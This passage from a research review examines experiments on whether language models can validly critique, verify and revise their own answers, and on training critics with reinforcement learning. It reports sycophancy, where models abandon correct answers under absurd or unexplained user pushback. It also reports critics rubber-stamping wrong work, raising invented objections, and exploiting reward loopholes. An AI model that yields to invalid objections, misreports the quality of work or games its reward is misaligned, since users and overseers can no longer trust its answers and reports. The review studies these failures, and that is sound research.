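| 1 | – | 76.7% (single answer) |
| 3 | – | 82.5% |
| 6 | 83.2% | 85.3% |
| 9 | 83.0% | 88.2% |

Debate seems to gain more than six points over a single answer, but it scores lower than a vote among the same number of answers, by about two points with six answers and five with nine. The second round of debate didn't help, while adding three more answers to the vote gained almost three points. Huang and colleagues conclude that debate works here as a roundabout way of voting. They did not compare voting with a single model revising itself, but in their tests self-revision did not improve on a single answer.

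Voting fails when the model's most common answer is wrong. This happens on harder puzzles, which are a better test of whether a model can recognise a right answer among many wrong ones.

### GPT-4 as author and checker

Stechly and colleagues chose puzzles for which a short program can check any answer perfectly. They gave GPT-4 100 problems of each of these kinds:

- *Game of 24:* combine four numbers with basic arithmetic to make 24.
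- *Graph colouring:* colour the points of a small network so that no linked points match.
- *Planning:* find a sequence of moves that rearranges stacks of blocks. This task, Blocksworld, also came in a version with disguised names, Mystery Blocksworld.

In the self-critique condition, GPT-4 proposed an answer and then judged it in a separate query. If it accepted the answer, the loop stopped. Otherwise, the researchers added its criticism to a prompt containing all the earlier attempts and asked again, for up to 15 rounds. In other conditions, a program judged the answers. The table gives the number of problems solved out of 100.

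| Method | Game of 24 | Graph colouring | Blocksworld | Mystery Blocksworld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 5 | 16 | 40 | 4 |
| GPT-4 judges its own answers | 3 | 2 | 55 | 0 |
| GPT-4 judges them after reasoning step by step | 32 | 0 | 53 | 5 |
| Program judges, feedback is "wrong" | 36 | 38 | 60 | 10 |
| Program judges, feedback names first error | 38 | 37 | 87 | 8 |
| Program judges, feedback names every error | – | 34 | 83 | 6 |
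| Program judges, no feedback, 15 tries | 28 | 40 | 68 | 9 |
| Program judges, no feedback, 25 tries | 42 | 44 | 72 | 14 |
| Most common of 15 answers | 6 | 14 | 42 | 4 |

When GPT-4 critiqued its own answers without step-by-step reasoning, its score fell on three tasks and rose on Blocksworld. Replacing GPT-4 as the judge with a perfect one raised the score on all four tasks. GPT-4 wrote the answers in both cases, so much of the difference comes from the judging.

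Stechly and colleagues tested GPT-4's judgement by giving it solutions whose correctness they knew. They call the rejection of a correct answer a false negative, which is a false alarm in this report's terms. The next table gives the error rates and the balanced accuracy calculated from them, which would be 50% for a coin toss.

| Task | Right answers rejected | Wrong answers accepted | Balanced accuracy | Balanced accuracy, step by step |
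|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 20.7% | 10.4% | 84% | 98% |
| Graph colouring | 95.8% | 6.5% | 49% | 65% |
| Blocksworld | 15.5% | 18.6% | 83% | 84% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 97.1% | 0.5% | 51% | 62% |

GPT-4 rejected nearly every solution to graph colouring and Mystery Blocksworld problems, whether right or wrong. Its accuracy was 72% on graph colouring and 80% on Mystery Blocksworld only because most of the solutions in the test were wrong. When it criticised and revised its own answers, it rejected good ones and replaced them with worse ones.

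The Game of 24 result needs a different explanation, because GPT-4 judged these solutions fairly well and the loop still failed. Part of the reason is that only about 5 of 100 first answers were right. At the measured rates, GPT-4 would accept about 4 of those and about 10 of the 95 wrong ones, so most of the answers it accepted would be wrong. GPT-4 was also worse at judging its own work. Most of the test solutions came from the researchers, and GPT-4 correctly judged between 83% and 96% of the wrong ones they had made up, but its verdict was correct for only 71% of 100 expressions it had written itself.

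When asked to reason step by step before judging, GPT-4 rejected only 4.3% of right answers on this task and accepted 0.2% of wrong ones, and the loop solved 32 problems instead of 3. This result is in the paper's appendix, and it makes a better case for self-critique than the headline findings do. GPT-4 decided when to stop without help from a program, and it solved over five times as many problems as a vote among 15 answers did. It also wrote 17 times as much text while checking. On graph colouring, GPT-4 still rejected 60% of right answers even with step-by-step checking, and the loop solved no problems.

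### Whether the content of the feedback mattered

A perfect judge can both decide when the model should stop trying and explain what is wrong with its answers. Stechly and colleagues separated these two functions by reducing the feedback in stages. The judging program first listed every error, then only the first one, and then reported only that the answer was wrong. Finally, they gave GPT-4 the original question each time, with no record of earlier attempts, until the program accepted an answer or the tries ran out.

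On graph colouring, all these versions solved between 34 and 40 problems in 15 rounds, and GPT-4 did no better with an exact list of clashing points than with no feedback. On Mystery Blocksworld, they solved between 6 and 10. Feedback may have helped a little in Game of 24, where GPT-4 solved 28 problems in 15 tries without it and 36 to 38 with it. However, GPT-4 solved 42 without feedback when it had 25 tries.

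Valid, specific criticism helped GPT-4 a lot on one of the four tasks, Blocksworld. It solved 60 of 100 problems when the feedback was only "wrong" and 87 when the feedback named the first error, a difference that is unlikely to be chance. Stechly and colleagues write that there was "very little difference" between the three kinds of feedback, but that isn't true of this task. Perhaps it helps to know which move fails because the moves before it can stay, whereas changing one colour in a network may cause new clashes elsewhere.

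GPT-4's own objections were often invalid. When shown 100 correct colourings, it cited a nonexistent link in 72 responses and misstated a colour in 29. A user without a checking program would have had to find the invented links by hand. In Game of 24, GPT-4 sometimes worked out that an expression came to 24 and still marked it wrong.

### The user as Clever Hans's questioner

The condition without feedback gives a way to measure the Clever Hans effect that Kambhampati describes. Suppose a user who knows the solution to a graph-colouring puzzle asks GPT-4 to solve it. The user types "Are you sure?" whenever the answer is wrong, and thanks the model and stops when it is right. In the transcript, GPT-4 appears to notice and correct its mistakes.

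In the experiment, the program sent GPT-4 the same question each time, without even asking "Are you sure?", and stopped when an answer was right. That stopping rule accounted for the entire rise in GPT-4's score, from 16 problems to 40. A user who knows the answer and asks "Are you sure?" until the model gets it right has the same effect, but may believe that the model corrected itself because they never told it where the fault was.

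Choosing when to stop only works if the model sometimes produces the right answer. If GPT-4 had an independent 16% chance of success on every try at every graph, 15 tries would have solved about 93 of the 100. It solved 40, so it must have rarely or never found a colouring for many of the graphs. On those, asking again would seldom have helped even a user who could recognise a correct answer. The effect can be large with more tries. On Game of 24, 150 tries with the checking program solved 70% of the problems.

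On Blocksworld, repeated tries without feedback raised the score from 40 to 68, and naming the first error raised it to 87. Choosing when to stop therefore accounts for 28 of the 47 extra problems solved, and the feedback may account for the other 19. If it does, the model made use of the criticism, although the program wrote it.

### Choosing among its own answers

The result of a revision experiment depends on both how well the model judges answers and how well it rewrites them. Jiang and colleagues tested judging without rewriting by having a model write several answers to a question and then pick the best. They compared its pick with one chosen at random from the same answers. Any improvement over the random choice is a form of the generation-verification gap in which the verifier keeps exactly one answer.

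One study had 14 models choose among their own answers to school mathematics problems, trivia questions, questions that invite common misconceptions, and open-ended instructions, and compared their choices with random picks. In 54 of 56 comparisons, the model's choices were not significantly better than the random picks. The smallest Llama-2 base model did much worse than random on trivia, where 20.2% of its choices were right, against 37.1% of the random picks. GPT-4 Turbo's choices beat the random picks by 0.7 points on mathematics, 0.2 on trivia and 1.7 on the misconception questions.

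The lack of significant gains doesn't prove that the models had no judgement. GPT-4 Turbo's answers to the mathematics problems were already 93.6% right, so on many questions it had no better answer to choose. The strongest models also came out slightly ahead on nearly every task. This is easier to explain if they had a little judgement and few chances to show it than if they had none.

Jiang and colleagues then made the choice easier. For trivia, they replaced the wrong answers with right answers to other questions, and for mathematics they multiplied or divided the wrong figures by 100. The models chose correctly more often, and much more often on trivia. Evidently the models could reject an answer that didn't fit the question, but they had more trouble with wrong answers they had produced themselves, which are the ones that matter in self-critique.

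### Finding an error and repairing it

Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors*, tested whether models can find the fault in an answer, which they don't have to do to pick the best of several. They collected 2,186 step-by-step solutions that Google's PaLM 2 wrote for five kinds of puzzle, such as sorting words alphabetically or tracking objects as people swap them. For four of the five kinds, at least three people without special expertise marked the first wrong step in each solution, and they agreed almost perfectly.

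The researchers then asked five models to give the number of the first wrong step or say that there was none. GPT-4 was the most accurate, at 52.9%, followed by GPT-4 Turbo at 48.3%, PaLM 2 at 24.7% and GPT-3.5 at 14.8%. Only PaLM 2 was criticising its own work. Its score may not apply to ordinary self-criticism, because the researchers had deliberately collected mostly failed solutions.

GPT-4 got its best result when it judged each step in a separate query. But the models tended to raise more false alarms this way than when they judged a whole solution at once. Tyen and colleagues suggest this is because each query gives the model another chance to flag an error. If a model wrongly rejects 5% of sound steps, and its errors are independent, it will find fault with about 40% of flawless ten-step solutions. A reviewer who asks a model to check a long document line by line faces the same problem.

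To test repair, the researchers gave PaLM 2 the location of the first error in its solution. The model rewrote that step until it produced a different one, with a limit of eight attempts, and then continued from there. This corrected 18% to 44% of the solutions with wrong final answers, depending on the puzzle. Some solutions had reached the right answer despite a faulty step, and the procedure made 0% to 11% of those wrong. When the researchers picked the step at random, the model corrected only 5% to 22% of the wrong answers and made 7% to 16% of the right ones wrong.

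The paper's title adds that models can correct errors when given the location. The experiment supports a narrower claim, because PaLM 2 only had to write something else at the right place and continue, which didn't require understanding the objection. The location still clearly helped, and people supplied it. In a simulation with less reliable locations, the gains exceeded the losses on most puzzles once about 60% to 70% of the locations were right. None of the five models located errors that accurately overall.

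Knowing exactly where the mistakes are may not be enough to improve accuracy when most answers are already right. On the object-tracking puzzle, Tyen and colleagues calculate that their method would raise an initial accuracy of 50% to 68.6% but lower an initial accuracy of 99% to 92.8%. The 92.8% figure is rough because they had only 45 solutions with right answers for most puzzles.

### The same error in the user's text

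A model might fail to correct a mistake in its own answer because it lacks the knowledge to do so, or because it treats its own text differently from other people's. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) separates these causes by planting the same error either in a user's message or in the model's own earlier output. If a model corrects the error in the user's message but not in its own output, lack of knowledge can't explain the failure.

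Across 14 models without special training in reasoning, the paper reports a "blind spot" of 64.5%. This measures how far models fail to correct errors in their own text that they do correct in a user's. Because the models are able to correct these errors, the problem differs from the shared misconceptions that make a model approve its own false leap-year rule.

The researchers trace the blind spot to a pattern in the models' internal activity that reflects whose turn it is in the conversation. When they shifted the activity along that pattern, the models began to correct themselves. Examples of error correction in the training data reduced the blind spot. Inserting a word like "Wait" also prompted corrections, apparently through a largely separate mechanism.

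The 64.5% figure applies to planted errors and doesn't estimate how often models overlook mistakes in normal use. For errors the models had made themselves, the paper could show only that the model had the knowledge to catch the error in at least 4.3% to 10.8% of cases. Even so, the blind spot is another reason to move a draft to a new conversation and present it as someone else's work before asking for criticism, though the experiment doesn't show how many of the extra objections would be valid.

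### Which designs give a fair test

Kamoi and colleagues sort the literature by two questions. The first is whether a model can improve its answers using only its own abilities. The second is whether it can improve its best possible first answers using outside information. Reflexion's results on HotpotQA address only the second question, because an answer key determined whether each answer was correct. The word-list task in Self-Refine addresses neither, because the first prompt left out part of the task.

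Kamoi and colleagues reviewed the field in 2024 and found no study in which a model improved its answers on general tasks using only feedback from a prompted model. They did find successes with reliable outside feedback, after large-scale fine-tuning, and on a few tasks that suit self-correction unusually well.

An experiment that tests a model's own abilities must also guard against the Clever Hans effect, in which the model responds to cues from the questioner. The simplest protection is to ask for a review in the same words after every answer, right or wrong, for a number of rounds fixed in advance. The request should leave open whether there is a fault. The results should count right answers that became wrong as well as wrong answers that were corrected, and they should be compared with independent answers produced with the same amount of computation. Huang and colleagues' runs without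 the answer key meet most of these conditions, but many of their prompts invited criticism, and they made the equal-computation comparison only for debate.

To find out whether a model can tell its valid objections from its invalid ones, researchers would also have to check each objection, as Stechly and colleagues did with the links and colours in GPT-4's critiques. A program can check every claim about a puzzle, but an expert has to check objections to an essay or a scientific paper.

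### What still holds for reasoning models

None of these experiments used reasoning models, which their developers train to write out long reasoning before they answer. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026) repeated Tyen and colleagues' error-finding test with several such models. It concludes that they have begun to develop the ability to identify and reason about their own errors, so Tyen and colleagues' title is a poor guide to current models. However, PaLM 2 wrote the solutions in that test, and *Self-Correction Bench* gives a reason not to assume that a model that finds errors in another model's work will find them in its own. The 2026 paper also includes a test closer to self-criticism, in which the researchers disturb a model's own reasoning partway through with anything from harmless changes to random noise and deliberate sabotage.

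The broader claim that models can't improve their reasoning without outside feedback no longer holds for every task. In Stav and colleagues' satisfiability experiment, newer models became more accurate even though no answer key was used to decide when they should revise. Stechly and colleagues had already seen a similar result on Game of 24 when GPT-4 reasoned before judging. In both tasks, a model can check an answer with a short, definite procedure.

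Newer models still raise false alarms, as *MatSciBench* showed when revision made correct answers wrong. The objections to the early methods also apply to any model. A loop that stops once the answer is right overstates how well the model corrects itself, and a revised answer needs to be compared with a second independent one, which Stav and colleagues did not do.

Reasoning models make these before-and-after comparisons harder to interpret, because they often check their work before giving a first answer. A separate round of self-criticism then measures only whether the model can find errors that its earlier checking missed. If accuracy hardly changes, the model may be a poor critic, or it may have already found most of the errors it could find before giving its first answer.

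## Training models to raise only real objections

In most of these experiments, nobody had trained the models to criticise; they had only been prompted to write reviews. Their false alarms might therefore come from lack of practice rather than a fixed limit. Several groups have tested this with reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts, each attempt receives a score called the reward, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. Scoring requires an existing way to tell good criticism from bad, at least roughly, such as an answer key, a test suite, a group of experts or another model.

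### Rewarding the second answer

An early success came from Google DeepMind. In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) asked Gemini 1.5 Flash to solve competition mathematics problems and then to correct the error, "if any". Before training, being asked to correct itself lowered the model's accuracy from 52.6% to 41.4%.

The researchers trained the model to copy revisions that had turned wrong answers into right ones. It then changed even more right answers to wrong ones, because the first answer in every training example had been wrong. Adding examples of right answers that stayed right prevented most of this damage, but the model also corrected fewer errors. Ordinary reinforcement learning had a similar result, as the model learned to give its best answer first and leave it unchanged.

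Their method, SCoRe, has two stages. The first rewards right second answers while keeping first answers close to the original model's, so the model can increase its reward only by revising. The second rewards both answers and adds a bonus of α × (r₂ − r₁), where α is a positive constant and r₁ and r₂ are the scores of the first and second answers (1 if right, 0 if wrong). The model therefore gains α for correcting a wrong answer and loses α for changing a right answer to a wrong one.

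After training, accuracy rose from 60.0% on the first answer to 64.4% on the second. Before training, revision had lowered accuracy by 11.2 points. Nearly all of the 15.6-point improvement in the effect of revision came from leaving right answers alone. The model now changed a right answer to a wrong one on 1.4% of problems, down from 15.8%, and corrected a wrong one on 5.8%, up from 4.6%. On Python problems, where the team trained another Gemini model, more of the improvement came from corrections.

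The gain also held when both methods generated the same number of solutions. With 32 solutions per problem, a majority vote raised accuracy by 7.4 points, while using half of the 32 for revisions raised it by 10.5. An answer checker supplied the rewards in training, but the model had no access to it in the test. However, SCoRe never requires the model to state an objection, so the result can't show whether the model found the fault or just solved the problem better the second time.

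### Why rewarding improvement is not enough

A critic that writes feedback for another model has to state its objections. An obvious way to reward it is to check whether the other model's revised answer is right. *CTRL*, the method in *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), does this for code by running the revised program.

This reward is flawed because it depends on what the author does with the feedback. If the critic invents a fault in step 3 of a correct answer and the author ignores it, the final answer is still right, so the critic earns full reward for a false alarm. A critic that correctly reports an error earns nothing if the author can't fix it.

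In *Critique-RL*, Xi, Huang and colleagues (2026) tried three rewards of this kind on school mathematics. Two, given for a right final answer or an improvement, produced overcautious critics that encouraged the author to change nothing. The third was largest for correcting a wrong answer. It produced aggressive critics, which led to more corrections but did little to reduce the number of right answers made wrong. Under each reward, the critic became better at judging either right or wrong answers and worse at judging the other kind.

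Critique-RL therefore rewards judgement separately. The first stage rewards the critic when its verdict on the original answer matches the answer key, regardless of what happens afterwards. The second stage keeps that reward, adds another when the revised answer is right, and penalises the critic for drifting too far from its first-stage version. The author model stays the same throughout.

The table compares the result with a critic trained only on example critiques. All figures are percentages. The author and critic are versions of the same Qwen2.5 model.

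| Model size and test | Right answers without a critic | Right after feedback, examples only | Right after feedback, Critique-RL | Correct verdicts, examples only | Correct verdicts, Critique-RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, competition mathematics | 36.9 | 44.2 | 48.6 | 66.5 | 82.8 |
| 3B, school mathematics | 66.0 | 69.1 | 75.9 | 76.3 | 87.4 |
| 3B, multiple-choice algebra | 50.0 | 46.5 | 56.7 | 62.0 | 69.9 |
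| 7B, competition mathematics | 45.7 | 51.8 | 58.4 | 67.6 | 85.2 |
| 7B, school mathematics | 75.7 | 78.8 | 87.7 | 79.4 | 90.4 |
| 7B, multiple-choice algebra | 63.4 | 59.5 | 65.8 | 68.7 | 78.1 |

In the first row, a critic that called every answer wrong would have been correct 63.1% of the time. The critic trained on examples barely beat that figure, but the Critique-RL critic beat it easily. Rewarding only improvement, as *CTRL* does, raised the share of correct verdicts on this test to just 69.3%.

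An outside check still helped the trained critic. Using the answer key to choose which answers to revise raised the 3B author model's accuracy from 48.6% to 53.3% on competition mathematics and from 56.7% to 65.4% on the algebra questions.

Xi and colleagues also gave GPT-4o the reference solutions and had it rate 600 of the critiques. It rated 93.3% of them high quality. But they sampled only critiques that had helped turn a wrong answer into a right one, so the figure excludes all critiques that wrongly objected to a right answer or failed to help fix a wrong one.

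### Rubber-stamping and reference solutions

Another approach is to train the model on better examples of criticism. In *Self-Evolving Critique Abilities in Large Language Models*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2025) wanted a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model to write its own training examples. When they simply asked it to criticise wrong solutions, it often approved them step by step, which they call "rubber-stamping". Training on such critiques would have reinforced this behaviour.

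They therefore showed the model a correct solution first. The model wrote down the main ideas of that solution, then checked the solution under review step by step, stopped at the first error and wrote a correction. Sometimes, though, it approved every step and then rejected the final answer because it didn't match the correct one, reaching the right verdict without finding the error.

To remove such cases, the model rechecked each correction without the reference solution, and the researchers kept only critiques whose corrections passed. About half of the 665,000 critiques passed, from 91.8% on school mathematics to 27.1% on olympiad problems. The researchers then trained the model on 170,000 of the critiques without the reference solutions, so that it had to learn to find the errors itself.

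The gains depended on whose work the model was criticising:

- On deliberately wrong solutions, it reached the right answer 50.0% of the time, up from 39.7%.
- On an even mix of right and wrong solutions, the figure rose from 57.7% to 62.1%.
- On the original model's own solutions, it rose only from 61.7% to 62.9%.

The last figure, which matters most for self-critique, is the smallest gain. A separate test required the model to locate the first error and correct the solution. The model's score on that test, which combines performance on right and wrong solutions, rose from 37.8 to 45.0.

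The reference solutions seem to have been important. In a comparison on the same problems, critiques written without them led to a lower score for locating errors, 38.7 against 45.1. Another technique, planting errors in correct solutions, also worked less well here. OpenAI had used it with human trainers for its code critic, CriticGPT. The errors the model planted were simple and repetitive, mostly arithmetic slips and confused variables.

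### Checking whether the faults exist

A proof often has no final figure to compare with an answer key, so a reward has to depend on the argument itself. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, built such a reward at the Chinese company DeepSeek, starting from human scores:

1. A model wrote proofs for competition problems. Mathematical experts scored a random sample as 1 (complete and rigorous), 0.5 (minor errors or omitted details) or 0 (fatally flawed).
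2. The researchers trained a verifier to list a proof's faults and give it a score. Its reward was 1 − |its score − the experts' score|, provided that it used the required format.
3. Experts then rated the verifier's reports, and the researchers trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to reproduce these ratings. It checked whether the listed faults existed and whether they justified the score.
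4. The researchers trained the verifier again, this time multiplying its reward by the meta-verifier's rating.
5. Finally, they trained a prover that wrote a proof and then assessed it in the same format.

The third and fourth steps close a loophole in the second step's reward, which on its own would let a verifier give a flawed proof the correct score of 0, list three faults that didn't exist, and still receive the full reward. *OmniVerifier-M1* (2026) describes a similar problem in models that check images, where a model rewarded only for its true-or-false verdict can guess or rely on superficial patterns.

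With the second check, the average quality of the verifier's reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96, but its scores were no more accurate than before, so looking only at the scores would have missed the improvement. The meta-verifier both supplied the reward and measured the gain, so part of the gain may come from the verifier learning to write reports that the meta-verifier rates highly. New expert ratings of the reports would be better evidence.

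The prover had a weakness familiar from the experiments on self-critique. When asked to write a proof and assess it in one go, it tended to call the proof correct even when the separate verifier easily found flaws. Its new reward, again provided that the format was right, was

0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × (accuracy of its own score × quality of its self-assessment).

The verifier scored the proof, and a meta-verification score measured the quality of the prover's self-assessment. A perfect proof with an accurate assessment earned 1. A worthless proof earned 0.24 if the prover correctly called it worthless for sound reasons, and 0 if the prover called it perfect. This rewarded the prover for admitting failure, but always less than for succeeding.

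Experts did less of the scoring as training went on. For each new proof, the system produced several verifier reports and had the meta-verifier vote on those that listed faults. If enough of the reports giving the lowest score were upheld, the proof received that score. If no valid fault turned up, it received a 1. The team discarded unclear cases or sent them to experts. In the last two rounds, this procedure replaced human scoring entirely, and Shao and colleagues report that its labels agreed well with expert judgement. The procedure relies on their observation that confirming a reported fault is easier than finding one.

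In the final test, the model wrote 64 proofs for each problem and 64 assessments of each proof, then revised the best proofs for up to 16 rounds. No person chose which objections it acted on. Experts graded the proofs it rated highest and found that it had solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. It also scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition in which the best human score was 90.

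On problems it failed to solve, the model usually identified real faults in its own proofs, which is good evidence of judgement. Every problem it solved had a proof that passed all 64 assessments, but this is less informative because the search stopped once a proof passed them all. The result doesn't show how many sound proofs the model rejected along the way.

### Proof checking in 2026

*AdvancedMathBench* reports the strongest direct result of 2026 on judging proofs. It also rewards a verifier for analysis that agrees with the experts'. The trained verifier reads each proof eight times, and the system accepts the proof only if the verifier accepts it every time. On proofs held out of training, the system scored 82.1 on Rough F1, well above GPT-5.5 at a high reasoning setting.

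As with checking a solution step by step, more readings also mean more false alarms. If each reading independently caught a subtle flaw 30% of the time and wrongly rejected a sound proof 5% of the time, at least one of eight readings would catch the flaw 94% of the time, but at least one would also reject a sound proof 34% of the time. That may be acceptable to someone who wants one reliable proof out of many attempts, but it would be a poor trade for a reviewer whose objections an author has to answer.

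*An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that used model criticism for the first of these purposes. Three versions of Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra generated, checked and revised proofs in ordinary language, and a separate stage chose which to submit. The system had no formal proof checker, other tools or internet access. It scored 30 of 42 points at the 2026 Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. This is further evidence that models can select among their own proofs without a person's help, although the score measures how well the whole process worked, not whether each objection was valid.

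### Judgement supplied during training

In both SCoRe and Tang and colleagues' method, models wrote their own answers and critiques, but the researchers used known answers to judge which attempts were right. Kumar and colleagues, who describe SCoRe's training data as entirely self-generated, used an answer checker. Tang and colleagues, who say their method needs no external supervision, began with 452,000 problems that had known answers. At DeepSeek, experts first judged the attempts, and models trained on their scores later took over.

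The person or the answer key may therefore have supplied the judgement during training, even if neither is present when someone uses the model. The model's judgement is still real, just as a student who learned algebra from marked homework can still do algebra in an exam. Clever Hans could answer only while someone who knew the answer stood in front of him, but these critics work without such a person. The key's role in training doesn't tell us how far the skill extends beyond problems like those the model was trained on.

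Xi and colleagues tested critics on AIME 2025, a hard mathematics competition, where the model answering the problems got only 6.7% right. A critic would therefore give correct verdicts 6.7% of the time by approving every answer, and 93.3% of the time by rejecting every answer. The critic trained on examples scored 6.7%. Critique-RL raised this to 30.1%, but the critic must still have failed to reject at least two thirds of the wrong answers.

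In another of their tests, a reasoning model initially answered 21.6% of university-level questions correctly. Feedback from a critic whose verdicts were correct 24.4% of the time raised this to 29.8%. Critique-RL more than doubled the share of correct verdicts, to 51.1%, but the reasoning model's accuracy reached only 30.4%. Most of the gain evidently didn't depend on the critic identifying which answers were wrong, so the accuracy of final answers can be a poor measure of a critic's judgement.

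A critic can also learn mistakes from its labels. *ProofVerifier* (2026) reduces the work of labelling proofs more than twelvefold by relying on agreement between several models, with people auditing the results. If the models make the same mistake and the audit misses it, the critic will learn it too. *LeanPRM* (2026) instead trains a model to check ordinary-language proofs using a signal based on Lean, a program that verifies proofs written in a formal language. This avoids the problem, but most subjects have nothing like Lean.

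### Subjects without answer keys

Some of the benefit of training carries over from one subject to another. Tang and colleagues trained their critic on mathematics and tested it on an even mix of right and wrong solutions to science questions, where its score rose from 52.8% to 61.4%. Training on science problems instead raised it to 67.4%. However, on GPQA, a set of particularly hard science questions, the critic trained on mathematics did slightly worse than the original model. All these questions had known answers, so the test doesn't show whether the benefit extends to open-ended work.

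Research ideas are harder to check because someone has to run the experiment. *Verify Less, Evolve More* (2026) trains critics to judge machine learning ideas and compares two ways of training another model to propose them. One verifies every idea by experiment, and the other includes the critic in the training loop. With a 9-billion-parameter model, the critic version scored higher in all three areas, for example 48.59 against 33.05 in deep learning. With a 35-billion-parameter model, it scored higher in one area and slightly lower in the other two. A critic may save many experiments, but experiments are still needed to show whether an idea works.

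In code review, tests can help check whether an objection is valid, though they rarely cover everything. Trębacz (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, reports that OpenAI's model reviews every proposed change to the company's internal code, and that over 80% of developers' reactions are positive. This evidence from real work is encouraging, but a developer can like a comment without checking that it is valid. The same Codex model also generates code, so its reviews and its code may share some errors.

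Summaries and essays often have no outside check, so another model supplies the reward. Xi and colleagues adapted Critique-RL to news summaries by treating a reward model's scores as correct. The critic's average error in predicting those scores fell from 2.77 to 0.98 points on a ten-point scale, and the revised summaries scored a little higher. The critic had learned to predict the reward model's scores, which reflect real faults only to the extent that the reward model is accurate.

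Kim, Khalifa and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation*, show that a critique can look better without being more useful. On writing tasks, a judge model preferred critiques from larger critics, but on average these helped the same author model hardly more than critiques from smaller ones. Giving the same critique to a larger author model helped much more.

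Their remedy is a judge model that reads the draft, critique and revision together and assesses whether the critique names a real weakness, whether the author model followed it, and whether that aspect of the text improved. An 8-billion-parameter critic trained on these scores did better than a 120-billion-parameter critic without that training. When the researchers trained the critic and author in turn, the author's score on a writing benchmark rose from 72.33 to 76.72. This scoring helps avoid rewarding a critique for unrelated improvements, but it still depends on the judge model to identify real weaknesses. If the judge treats a deliberate ambiguity in a story as a flaw, the critic learns to object to it and the author learns to remove it.

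## Experiments in which a user objects to the model's answer

In everyday use, objections often come from the user, who may be right or wrong, and the model must either keep its answer or change it. Researchers use the term "sycophancy" for a model's tendency to yield to users without good reason.

A fair test needs both valid and invalid objections. A model that accepts every objection is right about all the valid ones and wrong about all the invalid ones, while a model that rejects every objection does the reverse, so both have a balanced accuracy of 50%. If a study uses only one kind of objection, researchers can't distinguish good judgement from stubbornness or a habit of agreeing.

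### A user who believes a wrong solution

Wang, Yue and Sun (2023), in *Can ChatGPT Defend its Belief in Truth?*, started with problems that ChatGPT had solved correctly. They had ChatGPT write a wrong solution to each one and gave it to a second copy of ChatGPT, which played the user. The two copies were told to work out the correct answer together. Each stated its solution, then they argued for two rounds. The researchers counted it as a failure by the model if the two agreed on a wrong answer. They ran two conversations per problem, one with the model speaking first and one with the user speaking first.

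Wang and colleagues kept the right answer from the simulated user to avoid the Clever Hans effect, in which the user's hints would lead the model to the answer. This also resembles ordinary use, since people often consult a model because they don't know the answer.

The table gives the share of problems on which the model gave way in at least one of the two conversations.

| Test | ChatGPT | GPT-4 |
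|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 41.6% | 32.0% |
| Formal logic | 79.2% | 19.0% |
| Common-sense questions (StrategyQA) | 22.8% | 8.7% |

Counting a failure whenever the model gives way in at least one of two conversations raises the failure rates. Averaged across individual conversations about school mathematics, ChatGPT gave way 24.1% of the time and GPT-4 18.0%.

Some of the arguments that worked were absurd. In one problem, ChatGPT had correctly calculated that 48 brownies were left. The user replied that 66 brownies were "equivalent to 660 individual brownies" and arrived at 480. ChatGPT apologised and agreed. The researchers read 30 of the failures in mathematics. In half of them, ChatGPT had simply conceded. In another 30%, it objected to minor points but missed the serious error, and in the rest it misunderstood the user.

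Uncertainty explains only part of this. On mathematics problems that ChatGPT solved correctly in all nine repeat attempts, it still accepted the user's wrong solution 35.1% of the time. The researchers also asked it to judge the user's solution before any discussion. It rejected 64.0% of these wrong solutions, but then accepted 37.4% of the rejected ones during the discussion. A model can evidently recognise a bad argument when asked to assess it and still accept it in conversation.

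These results date from spring 2023 and cover only invalid objections. Wang and colleagues point out that a model told to always disagree would have a meaningless failure rate of 0%.

### "Are you sure?"

A user can also challenge an answer without giving a reason. In the FlipFlop experiment, reported in *Are You Sure?*, Laban, Murakhovs'ka and colleagues (2023) asked ten models questions with a fixed set of possible answers and then challenged every answer, right or wrong. The models changed 46% of their answers on average, and their accuracy fell by about 17 percentage points.

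None of the five challenges named a fault in the answer, but their wording strongly affected how much accuracy fell. "Are you sure?" lowered accuracy by 8.1 points, and adding "I don't think so" increased the loss to 22.9. When the user claimed a PhD in linguistics, accuracy fell by 17.9 points, less than when the user simply disagreed.

All ten models changed wrong answers more often than right ones, so they had some judgement. If we treat each challenge as an objection that the answer is wrong, we can calculate a rough balanced accuracy from the averages:

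| Model | Wrong answers changed | Right answers changed | Change in accuracy (points) | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 79.7% | 54.9% | −19.7 | 62% |
| GPT-4 | 30.3% | 10.4% | −6.4 | 60% |
| Claude 2 | 69.7% | 53.4% | −24.8 | 58% |
| PaLM 2 Bison | 12.5% | 9.7% | −5.5 | 51% |

PaLM 2 lost the least accuracy of these four models, but it rarely changed its answers and hardly distinguished between right and wrong ones. GPT-3.5 distinguished between them best, even though it lost far more accuracy than PaLM 2 and ranked third on that measure.

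In *Room to Reconsider*, Lee (2026) found that the length allowed for a model's reply can change how it responds to an objection. He told small open models "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" after every answer to multiple-choice questions. When Qwen3-4B could write at most 96 tokens (words or pieces of words), it gave up 8.4% of its right answers and corrected 12.3% of its wrong ones. With 1,024 tokens, it gave up 13.6% and corrected 43.2%, and its accuracy rose by 5.7 points.

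FlipFlop limited replies to 200 tokens, which may have hidden some corrections. The limit can't account for most of its losses, though, because the short replies in Lee's experiment lowered the models' scores by no more than 2.6 points. Lee's gains may simply have come from the chance to reason, since the models had to give their first answer without any reasoning and could first work through the question when challenged. A neutral request to think it over might have helped just as much.

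A reply can also open with a concession and still keep the original answer. OLMo-2 7B, another model in the experiment, began 80% of its full-length replies with a phrase such as "You're right", but it gave up only 19.7% of its correct answers.

### When the objection comes with support

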